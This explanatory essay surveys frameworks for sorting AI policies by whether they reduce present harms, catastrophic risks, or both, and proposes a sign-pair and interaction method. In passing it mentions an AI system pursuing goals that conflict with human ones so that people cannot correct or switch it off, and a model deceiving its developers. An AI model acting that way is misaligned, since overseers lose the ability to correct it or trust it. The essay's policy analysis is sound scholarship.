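# Sorting AI policies by whether they reduce present harms, catastrophic risks, both, or one at the other's expense

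## What does it mean to sort AI policies by the harms they reduce?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, standards, public programmes and institutions through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use AI systems. People who want such policy to reduce harm disagree about whether to put first the damage AI already does or the disasters that more capable systems might cause or make possible. Sorting policies by the harms they reduce means taking one measure at a time, such as a duty to report incidents, and asking how it would affect both sets of harms.

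The present-harms agenda, often called "AI ethics", is to reduce harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and labour abuse. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna listed such harms in Scientific American in August 2023, including wrongful arrests and the wages workers lose when software manages them.

The goal of the catastrophic-risk agenda, often called "AI safety", is to prevent AI from causing or enabling disasters on the scale of a society or of humanity. One example is a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that AI helped design. In 2022 researchers showed that a model meant to find medicines could generate novel biochemical weapons. Another example is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human goals and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

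### The pause letter of March 2023

Researchers had argued about these priorities for years before the debate reached the general public on 22 March 2023. That day the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, listed dangers including a flood of propaganda, the automation of "all the jobs" and the loss of control of civilization.

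Some of the sharpest objections came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reports several of them. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist, objected that AI could worsen the risk of nuclear war or climate disaster without coming anywhere near human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously. Mitchell and her three co-authors, including Timnit Gebru, called the harms of AI "real and present" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They wanted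 regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

The two sides disagreed mostly about emphasis and agreed on a fair number of measures. Besides the pause, the Future of Life Institute had asked for new regulators, audits, liability for harm, tracking of large pools of computing power, and watermarks to identify AI-made media. The Stochastic Parrots researchers agreed with a number of these recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them singling out watermarking, which they had proposed themselves in 2021, and complaining that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) replied to critics that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers also concerned the institute, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges".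 It did not specify how the institute would divide its own effort. But in October 2023 the institute joined Encode Justice, another advocacy group, in a letter asking for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

The people who signed the pause letter did not all share its outlook. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. A large majority did not envisage the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many of the worries raised in the interviews belong to the present-harms agenda, including misinformation, job losses, corporate power and the working conditions of people who label training data. The 37 respondents were self-selected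 and can't be taken to represent all 30,000 signatories, but their answers show that it is unsafe to infer someone's whole view of AI from a signature.

### Three classes of measure

The letter combined several proposals, which are easier to judge separately than together. A pause in training, a liability rule and a watermarking requirement would each affect different people in different ways, and readers can classify each one by its effects.

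A *synergistic* policy reduces both present harms and catastrophic risks compared with a stated alternative. For example, requiring developers to report serious incidents would be synergistic if the reports led to fixes for both biased hiring software and models that help with weapons.

A *conflicting* measure reduces one set of harms and increases the other. For example, requiring AI companies to scan every private conversation for signs of weapon-making might prevent an attack while placing millions of innocent people under surveillance.

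An *independent* measure changes one set of harms and has little or no effect on the other. For example, a right to have a human official review a refused welfare claim would protect claimants but do almost nothing to prevent humans from losing control of AI.

All three examples assume effects that would need evidence. The definitions classify a measure by its effects rather than its sponsors' intentions, since a rule that legislators write to address terrorism can also reduce fraud. The classification also depends on which alternative the measure is compared with. A weak reporting duty looks synergistic compared with no law, but much less so compared with a stricter duty that it replaced.

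### What the sorting is for

Sorting policies this way can help set priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the split between the two fields as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention, preparedness and funding. A measure that serves both aims makes some of that struggle unnecessary. Synergistic measures need not always come first, though, because the sorting doesn't measure how much harm each policy prevents, and a strong independent measure may prevent more than a weak synergistic one.

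Sorting policies this way can also help build coalitions. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that a united community has more influence on policymakers than rival subgroups, who may come to look like ordinary interest groups. They think the time to unite is limited, because framings and interests harden as a policy field matures. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in the early 2000s and, on their reading, lost a chance to promote political engagement with the technology's responsible development. In contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, and a community of technical and social scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. These three cases were chosen to illustrate a thesis, so they can't show that unity caused the successes, but they make it plausible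 that division is harmful. Stix and Maas therefore look for measures that people can support without first settling their deeper differences (an "incompletely theorized agreement").

The third use, spotting side effects, may be the least obvious. An expert focused on one set of harms can easily overlook how a measure affects the other, and published research gives some reason to expect this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. Of these papers, 95.4% did little of either. The label for this group, "disengagement", need not imply hostility, since a paper on fair lending has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. Only 32 papers were written to discredit the other side, and ignoring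 the other field is far more common in this literature than the open hostility of spring 2023. Yet the two fields share several concerns, including transparency, the reproducibility of results and weak governance.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% were classified as "mixed". That label is easy to get, because the method counts keywords from a safety list and an ethics list, and one stray match is enough to make an author mixed. Even allowing for many mislabelled authors, many researchers evidently work on topics from both lists, though they seldom do so with colleagues from the other field.

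### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Much of the older literature calls present harms "near-term" and catastrophes "long-term". Both labels are misleading. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while systems that people fail to control could do serious damage within a decade. They add that the labels are slightly insulting, because people who work on "near-term" problems can seem short-sighted while those who work on "long-term" ones get to feel far-sighted.

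The second half of that objection has grown stronger. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that in 2020 the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen to under ten years. Häggström proposes abandoning the terms because calling an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion".

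There is a deeper fault, which Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already identified. The two labels run together at least four separate questions:

- *Capabilities:* does the problem come from today's systems or from much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts:* do the consequences arrive now or far in the future?
- *Certainty:* how well do researchers understand the problem?
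- *Extremity:* how large is the harm?

Each question is a matter of degree, and the answers can differ. Today's algorithms might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, in which case the capability is near-term and the impact is long-term. Confusing the questions also leads people to argue against claims their opponents don't rely on. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon, but Bostrom's case did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the two really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem today.

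Dori-Hacohen's complaint to Reuters belongs here too. 

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI systems can magnify other threats to humanity, as well as harming society now. They propose mechanisms but don't estimate how likely each is, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. If they are even partly right, sorting policies by when harms occur would hide some of the policies' benefits. For example, a rule against AI-made disinformation would be classed as "near-term", and policymakers might overlook whether it also helped governments think clearly in a nuclear crisis.

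"Ethics" and "safety" are not much better names for the two sides, because concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for someone jailed because of it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose using "AI safety" for all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, from bias and loss of privacy to large-scale terrorism and autonomous systems, and judging each effort on its merits.

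The line between "present harms" and "catastrophic risks" is also blurry. Surveillance is a harm today, and it might become a catastrophe if an authoritarian state had much better AI. But the terms at least direct attention to what happens to people, which is what a policy is supposed to change.

### Measures without camps

Bristow and colleagues capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to signal that they are describing stereotypes. The stereotypical member of Ethics cares about social harms, traces them to prejudice and unequal power, and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified. The Alignment stereotype fears human extinction, sees the problem as a technical one of giving machines the right goals, and thinks the excitement is justified. The two groups do differ in reality. People near the Alignment end find it much more plausible that AI will escape control, and they tend to favor protecting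 the greatest number of people, including future generations. People near the Ethics end give more weight to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

The two groups still agree on a lot. According to Bristow and colleagues, both doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, want strong regulation, and support many of the same policy proposals. Both also fear that design flaws built into the technology today will be hard to reverse. Within each group, people disagree about whether openly released models are dangerous, how soon AI will do most economically useful work, and how much anyone can influence the technology's direction. Many people fit neither group, including security professionals, open-source developers, regulators, people in the poorer countries where most of humanity lives, and enthusiasts who want AI to advance faster. The groups also don't divide along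 left-right political lines.

Their essay cites references but includes no survey, so it can show that exceptions exist but not how many there are. Public statements provide a few more exceptions. The signatories of a statement on AI harms and policy at the 2023 FAccT conference, a leading venue for research on fairness in AI, included both Gebru and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher. That year, Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, spoke for a working group with members from different disciplines and perspectives. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, the members agreed that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

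Bristow and colleagues go further than this evidence allows when they write that progress for one camp is likely to be progress for the other because the camps overlap so much. An overlap between groups of people is not evidence about a rule's effects. Two people who agree on nearly everything can still endorse a measure that helps one cause at the other's expense.

So we have to sort measures, which doesn't require deciding who belongs to which camp. For example, the Future of Life Institute and its fiercest critics both wanted watermarking. The institute wanted provenance and watermarking systems to help people tell real media from synthetic and to track leaked models. Watermarking is synergistic if it reduces fraud and also makes a dangerous leaked model easier to trace. If it only reduces fraud, it is an independent measure that serves the present-harms agenda, no matter how many people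 from the other side have signed in support of it.

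## Which frameworks have been proposed?

Researchers have proposed many ways of organizing the disagreement between the two agendas, but few sort policy measures. Others sort the people who disagree, the problems they worry about, laws, or research papers.

### Redrawing the factions

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made an early proposal in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He described two factions of AI experts: "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on radically transformative AI that may come later. Baum thought their quarrel wasted energy and suggested dividing experts by their reasons for developing AI instead. "Societalists" want to develop it for its effects on society, whereas "intellectualists" want to develop it for its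 own sake, as a scientific achievement. Under this division, people who worry about racist sentencing software and people who worry about human extinction are both societalists.

The regrouping depends on Baum's account of why people join each faction. Some futurists are researchers who dream of building a machine with general intelligence. Others argue on ethical grounds that if all lives count equally and most are still to come, even a small chance that AI will redirect the whole future outweighs almost any present problem. Among presentists, many AI researchers stick to current systems because speculation about distant ones seems unscientific and might damage their reputations, while other presentists want to fix harms such as discrimination. Each faction therefore includes people who care mainly about consequences and people who care mainly about the science.

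Baum names three ways for societalists to serve near-term and long-term aims together:

- *Social norms:* if more AI researchers regard benefiting society as part of their job, more of them will be available for work on both sets of problems. Baum would begin with near-term issues, which are easier to sell, and expects the norm to last until today's distant problems arrive.
- *Technical research:* some methods of preventing unintended harm may work for AI of any kind. Baum's example is a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which, according to Amodei, people from both factions praised.
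- *Policy:* work on near-term rules gives lawyers and officials expertise that governments will need later, and some rules and institutions may stay useful as the technology changes.

Only the policy proposal deals with measures, and it is the least developed. Baum borrows the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses's idea of wording policy in general terms, such as an instruction to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. Such a rule would still apply after almost any change in technology, but presentists and futurists would have to argue about which design is more beneficial. The argument about norms is also more a hope than a finding. Baum points out that norms against slavery and racism have lasted, but a researcher who has spent a career on fair lending won't necessarily turn to loss of control over AI when it becomes urgent.

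Baum deliberately looks for opportunities that "require no compromise or other sacrifice". This is a sensible way to begin a reconciliation, but it produces only candidates for the synergistic class and does not identify which measures conflict. All three proposals also use staff and money that could go elsewhere. Stix and Maas have continued the search for common ground, as have the Center for AI Safety and the policy researchers Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, who have listed measures said to serve both agendas.

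### From factions to issues

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), a two-page comment in Nature Machine Intelligence, argues that problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias are connected to the risk that AI will develop broad superhuman capabilities. Policies, collaborations and research directions chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people who care about those outcomes should pay attention to the present. People who work on present problems could also use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those who focus on the long term.

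Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh make a claim about cause and effect, which is the kind of claim needed to sort policies. But a link between two issues can do harm as well as good. A national agency that polices biased software might later have the staff to inspect dangerous models, or legislators might use its existence as an excuse not to create anything stronger. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh give a reason to look for such links, but no way to tell the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

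They also mix timing with knowledge when they distinguish the two sets of issues. In the definitions that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, near-term challenges are "immediate" and involve "fairly clear players and parameters", while longer-term concerns are "less certain". Prunkl and Whittlestone respond by separating four dimensions (capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity), which they use in two different ways.

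Prunkl and Whittlestone plot research groups by how advanced the AI systems they study are and how far in the future the impacts lie. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, focuses on the immediate impacts of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, concentrates on far-future impacts of systems ranging from today's to very advanced ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own work among the medium- to long-term impacts of fairly near-term systems, which they thought researchers had neglected. One such question is how today's data-intensive applications will gradually change people's expectations of privacy.

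People choose different places on the plot partly because the problems with the most extreme consequences tend to be speculative. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension between certainty and extremity is a central cause of the divide. People also differ in their values, such as whether we owe more to people alive today or to the worst off, and in their empirical beliefs about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it.

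The four dimensions sort research questions. They can also describe the harms a policy is meant to reduce, but they don't show whether it does, and one policy may belong in several places on the plot. For example, a rule that lets outside researchers inspect AI models might reveal bias in a current system and dangerous abilities in a later one.

Corporate risk managers compare unlike problems more simply, by placing each risk on a matrix according to its likelihood and impact. They then decide whether to tolerate the risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (an insurer, for example) or stop the activity that causes it. A competent manager would plan for both biased decisions by AI, which would rank very high for likelihood, and human extinction, which would rank very high for impact.

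This approach helps separate two disputes that people often confuse. One is about how probable the risks are and how bad the results would be. The other is about who gains attention, money or influence when a particular danger dominates the discussion. A critic can accept that AI might cause human extinction and still object that companies use the subject to steer regulation. No estimate of the probability of extinction would answer that objection. Some critics would also refuse to fill in the matrix, because they regard the choice of which risks to enter, and how to score them, as political. Even a matrix that everyone accepted would only rank the risks, without showing whether a measure that reduces one of them makes another worse.

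### Matching remedies to threats

In *A+AI* (2024), Don Byrd of Indiana University tries to connect measures with harms more directly, using a table of twelve threats and seven protections. "A+AI" means algorithms and artificial intelligence, since many of the threats don't require AI. The threats include disinformation, intrusive surveillance, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and the destruction of civilization. The protections are automatic prevention of misuse, research, licensing, other regulations, a pause in development, international collaboration and publicity about the threats. Byrd marks each cell "yes", "no", "limited" or "maybe", or leaves it blank where the effect is unclear. "Limited" means the protection would probably work against weakly motivated or poorly funded offenders but not against determined ones with resources.

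Each column shows whether one protection would help against both present harms and catastrophes. Publicity gets a "yes" for disinformation and a "maybe" for the destruction of civilization. A pause in development gets a "yes" in every row, which would make it the most clearly synergistic measure in the table. Yet Byrd writes that moratoriums are unlikely to accomplish much, partly because bad actors can ignore them. The two judgments are consistent only if the table's ratings are based on the assumption that developers would obey a pause, so a measure's class can depend heavily on assumptions of this kind.

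A more basic limitation is that the table has no way to show that a protection makes a threat worse. For example, Byrd wants social media platforms to offer to verify users' US citizenship, preferably by checking identification in person, so that foreigners can't secretly distort American politics. Collecting that information might make users easier to track, but the cell for regulation and surveillance is blank. Byrd calls the table a work in progress and warns readers not to take even the completed cells too seriously.

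### Why, how and where to intervene

Lawmakers face the sorting problem from the other end, with a bill in front of them and no clear account of which harm it addresses. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for the Institute for Law & AI, complain that the media call them all "AI legislation". Colorado's AI Act targets discrimination by automated decision systems, while California's SB 53 targets catastrophic risks from frontier models, and both have been hailed as landmark AI laws. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest asking three questions about any proposal:

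- *Why?* Which harm does the measure address: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic damage, security threats or psychological harm?
- *How?* There are seven design considerations, including whether to prevent harm or respond to it, whether to restrict attackers or strengthen defenders, how much power the measure concentrates, and whether anyone can enforce it.
- *Where?* Which of seven kinds of actor does it target? These are chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms such as online marketplaces, and end users.

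The questions about how and where are especially useful for sorting because answering them requires explaining how a measure is supposed to work. Export controls on chips might keep dangerous abilities from a hostile state, but they also slow medical research and climate modelling because they apply regardless of use. A rule for companies that deploy hiring software can set a limit on bias that regulators can check against real decisions, but it might do nothing about a general-purpose model that helps someone make a weapon. Measures aimed at one end of the supply chain may therefore be independent, though that has to be checked case by case.

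The design considerations also reveal possible conflicts. If governments encourage companies to release open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, a few large firms may find it harder to accumulate power, but keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious users also becomes harder. Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge this trade-off and expect most interventions to involve competing values.

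They leave out environmental harm from building and running AI and disputes over copyright. They also have no separate category for loss of human control, and SB 53 appears under security threats, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. *Mapping AI Policy* doesn't include a method for combining the answers. Two officials could agree on who a law targets and how it works but disagree about whether it helps one agenda at the other's expense.

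### What the two fields study

Academic papers are another place to look for common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh begin their study by distinguishing four ways of dealing with the tension between AI ethics and AI safety:

- *Radical confrontation:* people mainly try to discredit the other side.
- *Disengagement:* people avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality.
- *Compartmentalized coexistence:* people share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas.
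- *Critical bridging:* people set out where they disagree and look for specific projects on which they can collaborate.

They see some value in confrontation, which can expose hidden assumptions, and in coexistence, which can hold a coalition together. But they prefer bridging, specifically bridging research problems. They leave the harder work of reconciling communities and worldviews to others.

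They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers to find shared problems. (The total is 3,550 in one version of the study and 3,555 in another.) The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from the output of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that this may have skewed the selection.

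They first used software to find words and topics that occur together. They then drew up detailed lists of categories over three rounds: 60 risks and 79 mitigation strategies for ethics, and 56 risks and 70 strategies for safety. One of the two authors assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. The second pass is the main evidence of overlap, because it shows when an ethics paper fits a safety category or the reverse.

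A single annotator read only titles and abstracts, in random order. This reduces some kinds of bias, but it doesn't show whether another reader would have chosen the same categories. Abstracts are also short and could easily omit a paper's warning about side effects.

Besides transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, the two fields share four risks in this analysis: badly specified systems, undisclosed data, changes in the data a system encounters, and malicious use. Some mitigation methods also overlap. Researchers in both fields try to learn human values and preferences, make systems resistant to misuse, study how people interact with AI, explain how systems reach decisions, and work out the mathematics behind them.

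Other methods belong mostly to one field. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their work and try to understand and reduce bias, both of which are rare in the safety papers. Safety researchers monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, and trace circuits inside neural networks. Ethics researchers had not taken up the first method and seldom used the second.

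The wording of the safety papers has grown closer to that of the ethics papers over the years. This might mean the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may just be making scientific prose more uniform.

Their method deliberately excludes conflicts. They set aside cases where the goals of the two fields may be mutually exclusive, and accept that they may therefore underrate confrontation when compromise would weaken AI governance. They also leave open what should happen when the two fields recommend incompatible interventions. This is the most serious omission for anyone sorting policies, because conflicting measures are most likely to appear among those interventions.

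Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of content. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 published between 2020 and 2025. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, while the separate rates were 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall rate is higher than either because each collaboration between the two fields counts once in the total but lowers both fields' rates.

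The separation between safety and ethics authors is real but not extreme. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. Roytburg and Miller estimate that the figure would be 21.5% if the labels "safety" and "ethics" were distributed at random.

They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so most of that concentration comes from a few researchers having many co-authors, and only a little from the divide itself.

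### Why shared topics do not settle a policy's class

Topics that interest both fields don't lead directly to policies that serve both, because people can study the same topic for different purposes. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, whereas safety researchers want explanations to prevent failures. A law that entitles a rejected borrower to an explanation would serve the first purpose but might not help reveal that an advanced model was deceiving its developers.

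Ethics and safety researchers can study the same topic and reach opposite recommendations. Both study open-weight models, but ethics papers tend to focus on accountability and safety papers on misuse. Someone who values openness because it lets outsiders scrutinize a model may oppose the restrictions that someone worried about weapons wants.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, warns that safety methods which work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. If a regulator approved models because they had passed a test of such a method, the rule might reduce harm from current products but increase the risk from their successors. It would then be a conflicting measure, even though both fields had helped develop the method.

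A lack of overlap between research groups is equally weak evidence that a measure is independent. An incident-reporting law might help with the problems that two groups study even if the groups never write a paper together. A policy's effects depend on how companies, officials and criminals respond to it, which co-authorship figures don't measure.

Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that would come closer to measuring effects, at least for AI models. A benchmark might, for example, require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while also treating different groups fairly. Such a test could show whether improving one property damages the other, but not whether a law requiring the test made companies behave any better.

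### Has anyone scored measures on all three classes?

No published scheme appears to both classify policy measures as synergistic, conflicting or independent and report how far different raters agree. The nearest is a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that scores policy documents on their coverage of 24 risks. A document gets a 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, a 2 if it mentions it briefly, and a 3 if it sets out governance measures with clear procedures. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these scores to examine 684 US federal documents, including proposals that never became law. They found that security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance received more attention than most social, economic and environmental risks.

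A score of 3 on risks from both agendas doesn't show that a document is synergistic. The scores measure attention, and Hung and colleagues caution that extensive coverage does not guarantee effective governance. The scores also apply to whole documents, so a long bill with one chapter on deepfakes and another on biological weapons could score well on both risks even if neither chapter helped with the other's problem. And since the lowest score means only that a document doesn't mention a risk, the scale can't show that a measure makes a risk worse.

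*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a similar matrix that includes companies' voluntary commitments. It rates the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind above the European Union's AI Act on the risks most relevant to frontier models. But DeepMind's framework scores zero on economic and systemic risks, and Anthropic's scores 0.3. These ratings suggest that the companies' frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, but they don't show whether the frameworks help or hinder work on present harms.

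The MIT researchers tested their raters by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to *Mapping the AI governance landscape* from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that supplied the documents. They then chose one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the rest. Six documents is a small sample, and MIT reports that the model tends to mark a risk as covered whenever a document contains language about governance. In an April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI governance landscape*, the MIT team said that a systematic validation study was still under way.

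Even a perfectly reliable version would measure only whether raters agree about what a document contains. Raters would find it harder to agree about what a policy would do, because they would also have to agree on the alternative, how the people it affects would likely respond, and how one risk influences another. *The AI risk repository* (2024), MIT's database of AI risks, acknowledges that it could not capture interactions between risks.

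## How can one tell which class a measure belongs to?

To classify a measure by its effects, someone has to estimate what would happen with it and what would happen without it. For catastrophic risks much of the estimate will be guesswork, but people who write their guesses down in a fixed order can at least find out where they disagree. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Specify the measure.* Who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't?
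2. *Name the alternative.* This might be no law, the law already in force, or a rival bill.
3. *Estimate the effect on each set of harms,* compared with that alternative.
4. *State the uncertainty,* along with the assumptions behind the estimate.

"A duty to report AI incidents" is too vague for the first step. A workable version could require any company that sells AI systems to report serious incidents to a national agency within 15 days or pay a fine, and require the agency to warn other companies.

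The second step is easy to get wrong because a measure seldom eliminates the problem it targets. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting automated decisions because of bias could mean going back to human decision-makers, who are also biased. The benefit of banning hiring software is therefore the difference between the software's discrimination and the recruiters', which might be small or even negative.

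The third step needs different evidence for each set of harms. Researchers can study many present harms directly, for example by comparing complaints or error rates before and after a law takes effect, or between states with and without it. They still have to choose what to count. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many mutually exclusive, so a rule can reduce discrimination by one definition and increase it by another.

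Nobody can count the AI catastrophes a law has prevented, so an analyst can only trace how the law is supposed to work and judge each step. The reporting duty prevents a disaster only if a company notices a dangerous failure, the company reports it, the agency understands the report, other companies receive the warning, and they fix the flaw before someone exploits it. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all five would succeed about one time in six. The 70% is made up, but the calculation shows that a plausible sequence of steps can still be unlikely to happen in full.

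The fourth step should cover disagreement about the future as well as gaps in the data, since a measure's class may change under different forecasts of AI progress.

### Writing the result as a pair

The result can be written as a pair of numbers: (change in present harms prevented, change in catastrophic risk prevented). A positive number means that the measure prevents more harm than the alternative does, and a negative number means that it prevents less. The signs determine the class:

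| Pair | Effect compared with the alternative | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | Reduces both sets of harms | Synergistic |
| (+, −) or (−, +) | Reduces one and increases the other | Conflicting |
| (+, 0) or (0, +) | Reduces one and leaves the other alone | Independent |
| (−, 0) or (0, −) | Increases one and leaves the other alone | Independent, but harmful |
| (−, −) | Increases both | None of the three |
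| (0, 0) | Changes neither | None of the three |

A measure that scores (−, −) is worse than the alternative on both present harms and catastrophic risks. If the analyst instead scores the alternative against the measure, both signs reverse and the alternative becomes the synergistic measure.

The two numbers don't need a common unit, because their signs are enough to determine the class. An analyst might count present harms in wrongly refused loans and catastrophic risk in expected deaths. Adding the numbers together would require an exchange rate between the two sets of harms, which is much of what the two agendas disagree about. Each number can also hide a trade-off. A rule requiring tests of hiring software for racial bias might reduce discrimination but expose private information, because auditors may need data on applicants' race.

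The analyst should also say beforehand how small a change counts as "little or no effect". Suppose a law lowers the probability of a disaster that would kill 100 million people from 1% to 0.99%. It would be defensible to call that no effect, or to calculate that the law prevents 10,000 expected deaths.

Estimating each effect as a range rather than a single number shows how uncertain the classification is. If the estimated reductions in present harms and catastrophic risk are (5 to 15, −2 to 8), the measure almost certainly reduces present harms, but it could be either synergistic or conflicting, because it might increase catastrophic risk. Using only the midpoints, (10, 3), would make it look safely synergistic and hide the possible conflict, which most needs checking.

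### Two benefits are different from an interaction

The blog post *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call* recommends measures that help society directly while reducing the risks of AI. One example is better ventilation and air filtration in public spaces, which would slow the spread of Covid and flu as well as any virus that someone designed with AI. But AI doesn't cause ordinary flu, so preventing it doesn't reduce present harms as defined here. Filtration therefore scores (0, +) and is independent, and neither score counts its large benefit against ordinary disease.

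Another proposal in the post, stricter procedures at mobile carriers, is more plausibly synergistic. Attackers sometimes trick a carrier into moving an employee's phone number to a SIM card they control, so that they receive the employee's login codes. Stricter procedures would make this harder, which might reduce fraud that criminals already commit with AI's help and might also close off one route into a power company's network.

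In both examples one measure affects two outcomes. Scientists in several fields use "synergy" for something else, namely two causes that together do more than the sum of what each does alone. This is an interaction effect, and it belongs to a pair of measures. For measures A and B, the formula is:

**I = V(A and B) − V(A alone) − V(B alone) + V(neither)**

V is the amount of harm prevented. If the analyst counts from a world with neither measure, the last term is zero. Suppose the reporting duty alone prevents 4 units of harm, a new team of inspectors alone prevents 3, and the two together prevent 12, because the inspectors can use the reports to decide where to look. Then the interaction is I = 12 − 4 − 3 + 0 = 5. If the two together prevented 7 units, the interaction would be zero, and if they prevented 5, it would be −2. The analyst calculates I separately for present harms and for catastrophic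 risk, and the two results may have opposite signs.

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, call it the interaction contrast. They apply it to the risk of disease, so a positive result in their work means extra harm. One of their simulated cases shows why the scale has to be stated. One factor multiplies the odds of a disease by 4, another multiplies them by 5, and both together multiply them by 20. Measured by ratios, there is no interaction, since 4 × 5 = 20, but measured by differences there is a large one, since 20 − 4 − 5 + 1 = 12. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes both approaches. Differences suit policy better, because a government wants to know how many more people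 a second measure would protect.

Climate policy shows why one shouldn't assume that measures help each other. *Designing an effective climate-policy mix* (van den Bergh, Castro and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes positive, zero and negative synergy between two policies. In an extreme form of negative synergy, called "backfire", the combination does worse than the better policy would alone. The paper's clearest case is a government that caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits. If it then adds a target for renewable energy, power companies need fewer permits, the price of permits falls, and other companies buy the spare permits and emit more. The cap alone cuts emissions by X and the target alone would cut them by Y, but together they cut emissions by only X, so the interaction is −Y. With a carbon tax instead of a cap, the same target can add its full Y, as long as it pays for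 projects that were too expensive to go ahead with the tax alone.

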